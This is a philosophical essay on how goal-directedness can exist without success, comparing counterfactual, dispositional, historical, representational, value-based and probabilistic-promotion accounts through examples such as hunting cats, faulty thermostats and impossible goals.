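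David Lewis tried to save the explanation of dispositions by adding that the object must keep its relevant internal properties for long enough. For the cat, we would suppose that its psychology stays the same while it deals with the mouse. This excludes the salmon, but we still have to say which features of the cat's psychology must stay the same. The obvious answer is its goal, but we can't use that to define having a goal.

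Even if nothing inside the animal changes, something outside may prevent success. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey, say a hawk, that regularly wounds its prey instead of killing it. Tugby suggests that shadows cast by the prey might disorientate the hawk at each attempt. The hawk has the body and mind of a hunter and is trying to kill, but it would not kill the next animal it attacked. Similarly, a poison is still deadly when someone has the antidote ready, though it would not kill the person who drank it.

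In the third kind of counterexample, by contrast, the counterfactual is true but the agent lacks the goal. If someone had put down a bowl of cream, the cat would have gone for it, perhaps more eagerly than for a mouse, but it was not crouching to get cream. Similarly, the hawk would wound any prey that appeared, so the test wrongly implies that its goal is to wound.

A defender could reply that crouching helps a cat to catch mice and doesn't help it to get cream. If we asked what difference the crouching would make, and not just what the cat would end up with, we could rule out the cream. I think this is a real improvement, but it

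 does not help with the crying baby, since crying brings milk and cuddles equally well. Behaviour can also help to bring about things that are not its goal, as the baker's early opening makes the street safer.

### Why "unless something prevents it" is not enough

Most of these counterexamples involve some kind of interference, so it seems natural to exclude it. Woodfield considered doing this on Braithwaite's behalf by adding a clause that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles. The absence of anything essential also counts as an obstacle under this clause.

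The test then depends on what counts as an obstacle. We can't list every obstacle, because there are endlessly many besides salmon, shadows and cold weather. If an obstacle is whatever would stop the outcome from occurring, the clause means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. That is true of the cat catching the mouse, but it is just as true of the cat ending up in Paris. Every outcome passes this test, so it can't pick out the cat's goal. We could count as obstacles only the things that keep the cat from its goal, but then we would have to know the goal before applying the test.

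Replacing "no obstacles" with "normal conditions" does not help much. *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll 2017) follows Michael Fara in pointing out that interference is often normal. A tired person is disposed to fall asleep, but street noise commonly keeps people awake. If "normal" means normal for that disposition to show itself, the clause is trivial again. The ordinary sense of "normal" is especially unhelpful for goals that systems rarely reach. If shadows always confuse the hawk, it fails under the conditions that are normal for it.

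### Success in enough cases

The best reply for someone who wants to explain goals by counterfactuals comes from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions, which does not try to exclude interference. On their account, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to certain conditions if and only if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the actual and merely possible cases in which those conditions hold.

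In the cat's case, suppose that a mouse might have appeared in a hundred ways, all equally important, and that the cat would have caught it in sixty of them. The evening with the salmon is one of the other forty. It counts against the claim that the cat had the goal of catching the mouse, but it no longer settles the question. The account also deals with flukes. A sleeping cat might roll over and trap a mouse that ran under it, but this would happen in so few cases that we needn't say the cat was sleeping in order to catch mice. And since proportions can be higher or lower, the account fits the view that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

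Kroll objects that some dispositions would hardly ever show. His computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many tasks, which is why the computer has fans. But anyone able to build such a processor would know that it needed cooling, so it would overheat in very few of the possible cases. Manley and Wasserman suggest that some cases might count for more than others. Kroll, like Troy Cross before him, doubts that this is any better than an appeal to normal conditions, since we need a reason for those weights.

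Goals make it harder still to say what proportion is suitable. Someone who buys a lottery ticket to get rich may have one chance in ten million, but getting rich is still the goal. If one in ten million is enough, then the sleeping cat probably counts as hunting mice. We could set a low threshold for lottery players and a higher one for cats, but we would be choosing each threshold to suit a goal we had already identified. The cream is also still a problem, because it does not run away, so the cat would get it in a larger proportion of cases than it would catch the mouse.

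These difficulties do not rule out every counterfactual account, and Tugby doesn't claim that they do. The proportional account explains many ordinary failures, including those of a competent cat on an unlucky night. It is less successful at identifying which of several possible goals the cat has.

### Goal-directedness as a real disposition

Tugby suspects that counterfactual accounts explain things in the wrong order. Perhaps the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal of catching one, rather than the other way round. Nagel's supporters have to deny this, and they then need some other explanation of why the counterfactual is true.

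Many philosophers now take a similar view of dispositions. They hold that a disposition is a real feature of a thing, called a power, that explains what the thing would do. Salt is soluble even if it never gets wet, and on this view it would dissolve in water because of a power it already has. The powers view of goals applies the same idea to the cat, the hawk and the thermostat.

Kroll describes a disposition as a state directed at an end. When something activates the disposition, either the end comes about at once or a process directed at it begins. If that process continued without interruption, the end would come about. Kroll admits that "without interruption" could be another empty escape clause, but he thinks it is legitimate here because a process directed at an end has a stage that counts as its completion, which an interruption can prevent. This resembles Landman's treatment of Mary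 and the truck, in which we follow her crossing beyond the point where it actually stopped. But Kroll takes directedness as basic and does not explain it. Manley and Wasserman complained that we understand this directedness no better than we understand dispositions.

Kroll holds that even an electron's charge is directed at an end, but hardly anyone would say that an electron has goals. Tugby therefore keeps part of the older theory and proposes that a system is goal-directed when it is complex and has plastic and persistent powers. A marble has the power to roll but, unlike a homing missile, it does not correct itself when knocked off course. The missile is goal-directed in a latent sense before launch and in an active sense afterwards. A thermostat that nobody ever switches on is also goal-directed in the latent sense.

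On this view, failure is to be expected. The hawk has the power to kill prey because it has the right body and psychology, and the shadows only stop that power from showing. The machine that overshoots may likewise have the power to reach the light, even though its badly adjusted steering stops that power from showing, because Tugby allows the interference to come from inside the system.

It may still seem mysterious that a state of the hawk could be directed at a kill that never happens. Tugby answers that the power is directed at a type of event, killing prey, and not at any particular kill. He believes that a type exists even if nothing of that type ever occurs, a view that goes back to Plato. Philosophers who follow Aristotle usually hold that a type exists only if it has at least one instance, so they have difficulty with goals that nothing has ever reached.

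The powers view is less helpful with Scheffler's cat. Tugby says that a system's goal is whatever its characteristic powers are directed at, but a cat has powers to catch mice, to catch birds and to lap cream. Kroll's idea of activation suggests that only one of these powers produced the crouching, but we still need to know what makes it the mouse-catching power. The view allows there to be a fact about the cat's goal, but it does little to explain how that fact would differ if the cat were after a bird.

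In *Teleology*, a review of Tugby's book, the philosopher Alexander Bird (2025) raises two further objections. One is that powers may be unnecessary, because an ordinary property together with a law of nature can explain the same events in the actual world. If so, the hawk's failures give us no special reason to believe in properties that are by nature directed at ends.

Bird's other objection concerns two thermostats of the same design. One has a dial whose printing has slipped, so it heats the room to 18°C when the user sets it to 20. The other has a correct dial, and the user sets it to 18. The two have the same powers and both heat the room to 18°C, but Bird says only the first has failed to achieve its goal. Nothing has interfered with its powers, so interference can't explain the failure.

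Tugby could reply that the first thermostat has attained its own goal, which is 18°C, and that only its user has failed. This is plausible, because the thermostat would turn off the heat if anyone tried to warm the room to 20°C. But people do say that such a thermostat is not doing what it should, and the reply implies that they are talking about the user. Philosophers who want to attribute the failure to the thermostat usually appeal to what someone designed it for, what its ancestors were selected for, or what it represents.

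### Goals that nothing could attain

A power seems to be a power to do something possible. This creates a problem when a goal is impossible, and Tugby concedes that his account may not cover every such case. In an example he takes from Ehring, Smith is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith seems to have a goal, but it is hard to believe that Smith has a power to reach it.

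One option is to accept that nothing has the power to do the impossible, and conclude that some goals do not depend on powers. Tugby suggests, with Scheffler's work in mind, that intentional action might involve its own kind of goal-directedness. Smith could then have an impossible goal by having a misguided intention, while thermostats and hawks would have only goals they have the power to reach. This option has the disadvantage of requiring two theories of goals, when the original hope was for one.

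The other option is to accept powers that could never manifest. Tugby thinks his belief in types lets him do this for goals that only the laws of nature make impossible. Physicists reason successfully about frictionless surfaces, though the laws of our world may rule them out. He argues that their reasoning must be about a type, "being frictionless", and that this type must therefore exist. A car could have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless plane, even though it will never meet one. Likewise, Smith's efforts could be directed at the type "travelling faster than light", which exists although nothing can belong to it.

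Tugby does not think this works for goals that are impossible in logic or mathematics. Suppose someone tries to prove a false mathematical conjecture. Since the conjecture could not have been true, Tugby finds it hard to see how there could even be a type for its proof to belong to. He leaves open whether anyone can have such a goal. If they can, he says, we may have to accept a kind of goal-directedness that has no corresponding power. He also mentions, but does not develop, the idea of treating logical impossibilities as a kind of fiction.

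Hobbes spent decades trying to square the circle, so it is hard to deny that people can have goals they cannot reach. Counterfactuals don't explain his case either. Vetter notes in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* that the standard theory makes every counterfactual true if its "if" clause is impossible. On that theory, it is true that Hobbes would have squared the circle if it could have been done with straightedge and compass, but it is equally true that he would have become Pope.

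Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan have argued that some dispositions could never be manifested, including some that involve logical impossibilities. In one of their examples, which Vetter reports, Jane is disposed to be surprised if she sees a round square object in front of her. In another, Heidi, a mathematician, is disposed to produce a proof of a certain conjecture if there is one, but the conjecture is false and nobody has found this out yet. If Heidi has that disposition, a power to do the impossible is not absurd.

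Vetter thinks we can explain Jane's case by what she would do if she believed that a round square was in front of her. Heidi's case is harder, because believing the conjecture would not enable her to prove it. Vetter also argues against impossible dispositions in general. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so it is impossible for Hesperus not to be Phosphorus. If impossible dispositions existed, a good astronomer with no interest in logic might be disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, but not if Phosphorus were not Phosphorus. The astronomer's disposition would then depend on which name we used. Vetter finds this unacceptable, because real dispositions, such as a key's ability to open a certain door, do not depend on what we call things.

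Kroll makes the more limited reply that Jenkins and Nolan offer no example of a disposition that could be activated but could not manifest even in part. This matters for goals because pursuing a goal is an activity. Heidi can spend a year looking for a proof even if she never meets the condition "if there is a proof".

Vetter's argument may also count against treating every human goal as a power. A climber who does not know that Everest and Sagarmatha are the same mountain may set out to climb Everest while intending to avoid Sagarmatha. Vetter holds that trying to climb one is trying to climb the other. That seems right about the climber's movements, but less clearly right about the climber's goal. If people's goals depend on how they think of things, and powers do not, at least some goals are not just powers.

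Impossible goals can be connected with powers in a more modest way, without requiring a power to do the impossible. Heidi has an ordinary ability to prove conjectures of a certain sort, and she uses it when she works on the false one. The manager who tries to give three employees two shifts each when there are only five shifts is using an ordinary ability to draw up rotas. But the manager used the same ability last week on a rota that worked, so the ability alone cannot make this week's impossible rota the goal. The two weeks differ in the requirements that the manager is trying to meet.

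## Goals fixed by history or by inner representation

When a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out, its behaviour that evening and its abilities don't seem to show whether it was after a mouse or a bird. Some philosophers therefore look for the answer in the history that explains why cats crouch at all. Others look for a state inside the cat that represents a mouse, or ask what would be good for the cat.

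### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright defined goal-directed behaviour by two conditions, which Trusted (1987) quotes in *Teleological Explanations*. A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second condition excludes useful side effects. The baker's early opening tends to make the street safer, but that is not why the baker opens early, so a safer street is not the goal. Catching mice meets both conditions for being the goal of the cat's crouching. Crouching helps the cat catch mice, and the cat crouches because this works. It either learnt the habit by catching mice or inherited it from cats that fed themselves this way. Crouching doesn't tend to produce bowls of cream, so cream fails the first condition.

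Wright can allow for an evening without mice, because a behaviour can tend to have a result without having it every time. The meaning of "tends to" is less clear when the result has never come about. If it means "usually does", then a hawk that always misses its prey because of shadows is not trying to kill. If it means "makes more likely", buying a lottery ticket qualifies, but searching the attic for a will that grandfather never wrote does not. The search could count if we grouped it with attic searches in general, which sometimes turn up wills, but not if we grouped it with searches for documents that don't exist, which never succeed. Wright's conditions don't determine which group to use. If nothing has ever produced the result, as with travel faster than light, there is no successful group to choose.

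The answer also depends on when the behaviour must have this tendency. A rat that has learnt to press a lever for food will keep pressing for a while after the experimenter disconnects the lever. Pressing no longer tends to bring food, but we would naturally say that the rat is pressing to get some. Wright's conditions give this answer only if we apply them to the period when the rat was learning. In *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, Ringen (1985) argues that some behaviour learnt through reward is goal-directed on Wright's analysis, but suspects that our everyday idea of a goal is closely connected with belief and desire.

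That suspicion is strongest for people. The woman in the attic searches because she believes there is a will, and she would search just as hard if there were none. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior*, denies that intentional human action has the kind of causal history that Wright requires. Nissen adds that Wright cannot account for behaviour directed at an impossible goal when the goal doesn't require that behaviour. The manager's rota is an example. Filling all five shifts would require someone to work on Monday, but it wouldn't have to be Priya rather than Tom. Trying Priya therefore isn't a required step towards the rota and cannot lead to it, but it is clearly part of the attempt.

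### What helped the ancestors

In 1984 the philosopher Ruth Millikan made the appeal to history more exact by defining a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection favoured the trait in the organism's ancestors. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping blood.

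Sperm are the standard example of something that rarely fulfils its function. A man releases tens or hundreds of millions of sperm at a time, and at most one or two will fertilise an egg. Each of the others still has the function of fertilising an egg, since men make sperm today only because a few succeeded in earlier generations. A low success rate doesn't matter, as long as there were enough past successes to explain why the trait still exists.

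A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, so functions are not always goals. But the theory extends easily to behaviour if we take a behaviour's goal to be the outcome for which selection favoured it. A sperm's swimming is then directed at fertilisation, however unlikely that is. The hawk counts as trying to kill, because its ancestors fed on prey they killed, not prey they wounded. A kitten on its first hunt is already trying to catch prey. A salmon swimming to a stream that has dried up still has the goal of reaching that stream, because earlier salmon bred by returning to theirs.

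It is harder to identify a goal from selection history when several results usually came together. Crying brought our ancestors milk, warmth and protection, so we can't tell from their history which of these a particular baby wants at a given moment.

It also cannot supply a goal that no ancestor attained, because selection can favour a behaviour only for something the behaviour has done. Tugby mentions the sea turtle, which digs holes for its eggs with its flippers, whether or not flippers evolved for digging. Suppose a predator ate the first turtle to dig this way when she was halfway through the hole. It seems right to say that she was digging a nest. But no turtle had yet got a nest by digging with its flippers, so nothing in her ancestry makes a nest her goal.

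Millikan gives a partial answer to this, using the example of a chameleon. A chameleon on a background that no chameleon has met before may take on a skin pattern that no chameleon has had. The pattern still has the function of matching that background, because the chameleon inherited a mechanism for matching whatever is behind it. Similarly, people inherited a capacity to form desires and act on them, so a new desire can have the function of bringing about what is desired. On this account, Hobbes can have a goal that none of his ancestors attained. But the account works only if something already makes his desire a desire to square the circle, so history alone does not determine his goal.

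Another objection is that what an animal is doing now should not depend so heavily on its ancestry. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce a perfect copy of a hawk, the copy would hunt as other hawks do, but on this theory it would have no goals.

Barandiaran and Rama avoid this result by basing functions on how an organism maintains itself now. The heart's function is to pump because the lungs, the liver and the rest of the body need its pumping to keep going, and they in turn keep the heart going. On their account, behaviour is goal-directed only if the animal starts it in relation to a goal and adjusts it as conditions change. The animal must also recognise success, persist, or give up in a coherent way. It can do all this and still not reach its goal. In a well-known experiment, an infant finds a toy under one cloth several times, then watches someone hide it under a second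 cloth, and often still reaches for the first. Barandiaran and Rama hold that this reaching meets their requirements, and they explain the error as a lack of coordination between the infant's goals and habits of movement.

### What the system represents

The manager and the infant both seem to have something in mind that they don't get. Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) takes this as the basic case. An animal does B to get G if it does B because it wants G and believes B will help. When we attribute goals to machines, we are comparing their internal states with wants and beliefs.

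Fred Adams, who later denied that anyone can try to do what they believe impossible, proposed that machines have representations too. As Tugby explains, Adams thought a feedback system takes its signals from a representation of the target, not from the target itself. In a thermostat, the dial's position might represent 20°C, and the boiler can respond to the difference between that and the actual temperature even if the room never reaches 20°C. Similarly, the woman in the attic can compare each paper she finds with her idea of the will.

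A representation can also be of something impossible, because it can combine parts that make sense separately. The manager can check a draft against either requirement, one person per shift or two shifts per employee, but no draft can meet both. Hobbes had a different goal from the manager because his representation had different parts, the ideas of a square, a circle and equal area. Representations also explain how a climber can want to climb Everest and avoid Sagarmatha, since the climber has two representations of the same mountain.

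The usual objection is that thermostats, sperm and other simple systems don't represent anything. A person can read a temperature off a thermostat's dial, but that doesn't mean the dial represents a temperature to the thermostat. In Bird's example, the dial has slipped, so it reads 20°C while the thermostat maintains 18°C. If the dial's position represents whatever temperature it makes the thermostat maintain, we learn nothing from the representation that we couldn't learn from the behaviour. If it represents 20°C, that is only because people read the dial that way.

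Woodfield can accept the objection and say that thermostats have goals only by analogy. This is easy to accept for thermostats, but he would have to say the same about sperm and embryos. George Molnar argued instead that physical powers are directed at things as thoughts are, even without a mind, since a power can be for something that never happens, just as someone can think about a unicorn. Tugby finds this implausible, partly because it implies that electrons have intentional states. He also notes that we can have a belief about something without striving for it, whereas an active power works to bring about its effect.

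Teleosemantics, a more promising reply, explains representation by biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its supporters generally take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which toads approached dummy rectangles that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, although no food was present. A supporter of teleosemantics can say that a state in the toad's brain represented prey, because states of that type helped earlier toads to find prey. The toad was therefore hunting something that wasn't there, whether or not it reflects on what it is doing.

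This reply is not open to Tugby. He explains a function as a contribution to a system's goal, so he would be arguing in a circle if he explained goals by representations and representations by functions. Millikan avoids the circle because she explains functions by selection. Her approach can also address the problem of goals that no ancestor attained. Selection may explain how human brains came to represent lines, areas and equality, and Hobbes could then combine these representations into a goal that nobody had reached or could reach. But a sperm presumably doesn't combine representations, so this helps only with creatures that can.

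### Outcomes that are good for something

The philosopher Mark Bedau argues that theories based on behaviour leave out value. Nagel's requirement of independent variables was meant to exclude the ball in the bowl. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau, 1992), Bedau tests it on a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. The temperature and gravity are independent, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one. To meet a further requirement that two independent forces restore the system to its resting point, he adds a steel bob and a magnet. His last example is a very complicated contraption that still has no goal, even though its temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

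Bedau then imagines an animal that balances using an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as it would in any bowl, but its movement now contributes to a goal, and Bedau thinks this is at least partly because the movement is good for the animal. By "good for" he means that something serves the interests of a thing that has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but water running into a bath isn't good for the whirlpool it may keep going over the plughole.

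Appealing to value helps identify the goals of systems that malfunction. A faulty thermostat that keeps a house at 12°C is plastic and persistent with respect to 12°C, so that temperature counts as its goal under a theory based only on behaviour. Bedau can say that the people in the house benefit from 20°C, not 12°C.

It is less clear how value applies to a pursuit that always fails. The hawk gains nothing from its attacks and loses energy on each one, so the value has to belong to the kill it never makes. But many things the cat never gets would also be good for it, including the cream and a vaccination against cat flu. Value can therefore rule out some candidates, but it can't identify the goal among the rest. It may even rule out the right one, since a smoker who walks through the rain to buy cigarettes has a goal that is bad for him. We could say that the cigarettes seem good to him,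 but then his goal depends on how he represents them.

Bedau also considers the worry that his account is circular, since some philosophers explain a thing's good by its natural end. He replies that there are other theories of what is good for a thing, and that even if goals and goods explain each other, we could still learn from seeing how they are connected.

### Markers and mistakes

Hill and colleagues also think that goal-directedness involves a standard, but theirs concerns whether an action is correct or mistaken. Their main example is blood clotting, whose goal is to prevent life-threatening blood loss. Clotting depends on platelets, small cell fragments in the blood that cannot detect an injury as such. An injury exposes a large protein called collagen, and a receptor on the platelets responds to a short repeated sequence of three amino acids in the collagen. This activates the platelets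 and starts the clot. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a marker, meaning a physical thing that indicates something that may require action. The marker is simple and always the same, even though injuries differ in countless ways.

The same sequence can be present on a fatty plaque inside an artery when there is no injury. The platelets respond as usual, and the clot may block the artery. Hill and colleagues consider this a mistake because the goal is still to prevent blood loss, even though there is none to prevent. They use the same idea to answer an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised to Nagel. When the immune system attacks the body's own cells, Nagel's theory seems to imply that its goal is to destroy them. Hill and colleagues argue that its goal is still to destroy an infection, but it cannot distinguish the markers on those cells from those of an infection.

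Markers also end actions. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach has stretched, hours before the food nourishes its tissues. If it kept eating until its tissues had what they needed, it would eat far too much. So it stops before it attains its goal of nourishing them, and an observer who assumed that the goal of an action is whatever state stops it would conclude that animals eat to stretch their stomachs.

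Hill and colleagues hold that the goal is to prevent blood loss, not simply to form a clot wherever the marker appears. They argue that a different chemical would serve just as well if it indicated injury as reliably, and that responding to the present one is correct only while it reliably indicates injury. But here they assume that clotting is for preventing blood loss. They set out to describe goal-directedness before explaining it, and they take it as agreed that organisms have survival goals. To explain why preventing blood loss is the goal, we still need something like Millikan's history or Bedau's value, which in this case give the same goal.

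Some behaviour has to meet a standard before any outside result can show whether it works. A bird building a nest can't yet see whether chicks will survive in it, so Hill and colleagues conclude that it must build to an internal standard. Young zebra finches practise their father's song thousands of times. In recordings, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt is closer to that song. Such a standard is close to an inner representation, and an animal might be unable to meet it. For example, a finch that grew up hearing a song beyond its vocal range would presumably still practise towards it.

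The accounts give different answers when we ask whether a system that falls short still has the goal:

| How it falls short | Wright's conditions | Selected functions | Inner representation | Bedau's value condition | Markers, as Hill and colleagues describe them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops midway | Yes | Yes, if ancestors succeeded | Yes | Yes, if finishing would be good for something | Yes, and the action ended too early |
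| It lacks the ability | Doubtful, since its behaviour may not tend to succeed | Yes, if ancestors succeeded | Yes | Yes, if success would be good for something | Yes, and the action is ineffective |
| An obstacle blocks it | Yes, if we set the obstacle aside | Yes, if ancestors succeeded | Yes | Yes, if success would be good for something | Yes, and the action is ineffective |
| The object does not exist | Only if behaviour of that kind tends to succeed | Yes, if ancestors found such objects | Yes | Yes, if finding the object would be good for something | Yes, and a marker started the action by mistake |
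| The goal is impossible | No, except perhaps for steps the goal requires | No, unless a desire represents the goal | Yes, if the system can combine the requirements | Unclear | Unclear, except where there is an internal standard |

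## Promotion as raising the chance of a goal

Wright held that goal-directed behaviour must tend to bring about its goal, which on one reading means that it makes the goal more likely. Philosophers who write about reasons for action have tried to define this relation exactly, because many of them think our reasons depend on it. On a view inspired by David Hume, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would promote the satisfaction of one of their desires. Supporters of this view use the word "promote" because we often have good reason to take a step that may well not satisfy the desire.

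On the simplest definition, an act promotes a goal if the goal is more probable given the act than it is on some baseline. If G is the goal, A is the act and B is the baseline, then A promotes G when

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

where P(G | A) is the probability of G given A. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, compare two proposals about the baseline. Mark Schroeder's is that the agent does nothing, and Stephen Finlay's is that the agent does not do that particular act.

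Suppose a woman's parrot has escaped. She has a 2 per cent chance of getting it back if she does nothing and a 5 per cent chance if she puts up posters. She puts up posters, but the parrot never returns. She has still promoted her goal, because the posters raised its probability by three percentage points. If a hundred owners in her position put up posters, about 95 of them would fail, but all of them would have promoted their goal.

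The baselines can give different results in this case. Suppose that if she hadn't put up posters, she would have phoned the local vets, which would have given her a 6 per cent chance. The posters' 5 per cent chance is above Schroeder's baseline of 2 per cent but below Finlay's of 6 per cent, so they promoted her goal only by Schroeder's measure.

One might also doubt that an act can promote a goal that is never attained. In a note to *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, Behrends and DiPaolo (2016) say they sometimes wonder whether promotion requires the desire to be satisfied eventually, but they don't pursue the idea. For anyone who ties reasons to promotion, this requirement would have an odd consequence, since whether the woman had a reason to put up posters on Tuesday would depend on what the parrot did over the following weeks.

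### Choosing a baseline

Behrends and DiPaolo's best-known counterexample is about Debbie, who has three buttons in front of her. Pressing A or B would certainly satisfy some desire of hers, and pressing C would not. She presses A, but if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. On Finlay's baseline, pressing A does not promote her desire, because she would have satisfied it anyway. Behrends and DiPaolo find this hard to accept, since pressing A guaranteed what she wanted. They add that she clearly has more reason to press A than to press C, so she must have some reason to press A.

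They give two further cases against Schroeder. Julie presses a button that satisfies her desire, unaware that a man called Black would have satisfied it if she had done nothing. Schroeder's baseline is doing nothing, so on his definition she didn't promote her desire. In the second case, Austin will get what he wants only if he does nothing. Doing nothing can't make a goal more likely than it already is on that baseline, so on Schroeder's definition nobody could ever promote a goal by doing nothing.

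Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, defends the probabilistic approach. In Fischer's example, someone wants to read a letter today and could fetch it from the post box, but if they don't, their wife will bring it to them. Fetching it changes how they come to read the letter but not whether they read it. Fischer argues that if our reasons come from our desires, only a difference in whether we get what we want matters. Fetching the letter seems to promote the desire because causing a result and making it more likely usually go together, and we have trouble telling them apart intuitively in artificial cases.

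Other philosophers have looked for a better baseline. Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, compares the goal's probability after the act with its "antecedent intrinsic likelihood", which ignores outside factors such as Black. A fair die's intrinsic likelihood of landing on 3 is one in six, even if God would keep it rolling until it did. Debbie might have pressed C, however improbably, so the intrinsic likelihood of her desire being satisfied was below 1, and pressing A raised it to 1.

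Lin (2018), in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion*, keeps closer to the ordinary idea: to promote something is to make it more likely than it was before. If it was already certain that Debbie would press A or B, Lin says that she promoted nothing, and he thinks this is the right answer. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, object with the example of Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. He has an 88 per cent chance of training regularly, a 10 per cent chance of training now and then, and a 2 per cent chance of not training. His chances of finishing would be 95 per cent, 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. Before he starts, his overall chance of finishing is therefore

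0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.856

If he then trains occasionally, his chance falls from about 86 per cent to 20 per cent. On Lin's definition, this training works against his goal, although it is far better than no training. The result depends on how diligent he was likely to be, which seems irrelevant to whether a training session helps.

Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* avoids this by setting the baseline as low as possible. An act promotes a goal if the agent could have done something else that would have made the goal less likely. Occasional training then promotes Bertie's goal because he could have done none, and pressing A promotes Debbie's desire as long as she was able to press C.

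On this view, almost anything counts as promotion. In one of Elson's examples, he has $10,000 and wants $20,000 in ten years. His chance is 70 per cent if he invests the money, 10 per cent if he does nothing, 5 per cent if he gives half of it to charity and 1 per cent if he gives it all away. Giving away half therefore promotes doubling his money, because his chance would be lower if he gave it all away. Elson accepts this and says he could at least defend himself by pointing out that he didn't give it all away. Perhaps he could, but nobody who saw him give away $5,000 would think he was pursuing wealth.

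### When the chance is always zero

The choice of baseline does not help with impossible goals, for a simple reason.

1. An act promotes a goal only if the goal is more probable given the act than on the baseline.
2. If a goal is impossible, its probability is zero given any act and on any baseline.
3. Zero is not greater than zero.
4. So no act promotes an impossible goal.

Whether the manager spends ten minutes or the whole evening on the impossible rota, the chance of success is zero. Schroeder, Finlay, Lin and Elson all have to say that the evening's work does not promote the goal. Elson derives this from the more general principle that people can't promote an outcome if its probability is the same whatever they do. The principle also covers outcomes that are certain, so if Smith will die this century anyway, shooting him today does not promote his dying this century.

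Coates's baseline gives the same answer for the rota, and it may do worse with goals that are out of reach only because of the circumstances. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, take Coates to mean that anything that happens in some possible world has an intrinsic likelihood above zero. The woman searching the attic for her grandfather's will could have found one if he had written it, so the baseline for her goal is above zero. But he didn't write one, so the chance that her search will find it is zero, which is below the baseline.

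Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, uses an example to challenge the argument's first premise. Someone who wants to live forever can take a pill that adds a thousand years to their life. Sharadin takes the probability of living forever to be zero with or without the pill, but thinks that taking it plainly promotes the desire. If so, an action can promote a desire without making its satisfaction more likely, and the first premise is false.

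### Using the agent's own probabilities

The woman in the attic may be 30 per cent confident that she will find a will if she searches, and sure that she won't if she doesn't. By her own probabilities, searching promotes her goal. Hobbes's constructions promoted squaring the circle in the same sense, since he was confident that they would work. We would have to use his actual confidence, because the rules of probability assign zero probability to anything mathematically impossible. Elson's probabilities are objective chances or the confidence of a highly idealised thinker, and on either of these, Hobbes's constructions would not promote his goal.

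This makes promotion depend too much on what people believe. Sharadin mentions in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that putting up an umbrella full of holes does not promote staying dry. But if the owner hasn't noticed the holes, putting it up would promote staying dry by the owner's own probabilities. Conversely, the lifeguard's compressions may give the swimmer a good chance of living, but they hardly promote his survival by the lifeguard's own probabilities, because the lifeguard is almost certain that the swimmer has drowned. Using the agent's own probabilities also doesn't help when someone knows that their goal is impossible, because their own probability of reaching it is zero too.

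A middle option is to judge the goal's likelihood by the agent's evidence. If the grandfather once wrote to a friend about "my will", the evidence may support searching the attic even though there is no will to find. This is a good test of whether the search is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the search actually made finding a will more likely.

Some philosophers hold that if the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and earlier events settle everything that happens, every objective chance is 0 or 1. In that case, Behrends and DiPaolo point out, no act raises the chance of anything. The parrot that never came back would have had no chance of coming back, with or without posters, so even this plain case of promotion without success would no longer count as promotion. Other philosophers think that a deterministic world can have chances between 0 and 1. Fischer, who uses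 objective probabilities, accepts that either these philosophers are right or our world is not deterministic.

### Getting closer to the goal

Sharadin proposes counting partial attainment as promotion. If Julie wants six bars of chocolate and has three, a fourth bar makes the world fit her desire better. The life-extending pill also improves the fit, since living a thousand more years is closer to living forever. But an act can promote a desire without improving the fit. Filling an empty petrol tank promotes a driver's desire to be at the fair, though it does not by itself make the world more like one in which the driver is there. Sharadin therefore says that an act promotes a desire if it improves the fit or raises the probability that the desire will be satisfied.

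This "or" causes trouble when fit and probability change in opposite directions. Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. Someone offers to swap them for one ticket in a lottery of 100 tickets, with 100 bars as the only prize. The swap gives her a 1 per cent chance where she had none, so it promotes her desire, although it will almost certainly leave her with no chocolate. Sharadin and Dellsén solve this by combining the two in a single measure, the expected fit:

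EF(A, G) = Σ P(o | A) × F(o, G)

Here o is a possible outcome of the act, and F(o, G) is how well that outcome fits the goal, from 0 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. We multiply each outcome's fit by its probability and add the results to get the act's expected fit. If fit is proportional to the number of bars, keeping the chocolate has an expected fit of 0.49, and the swap has 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. They say that doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the first has the higher expected fit, so there is no fixed baseline. Keeping the bars rather than swapping them therefore promotes Annie's desire.

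Expected fit can increase even when the goal is impossible. For example, Agatha desires that none of her desires be satisfied. This desire can't be satisfied, because if it were, one of her desires would be satisfied. But she could take a pill that frustrates half of her other desires, which would seem to bring her closer to her goal.

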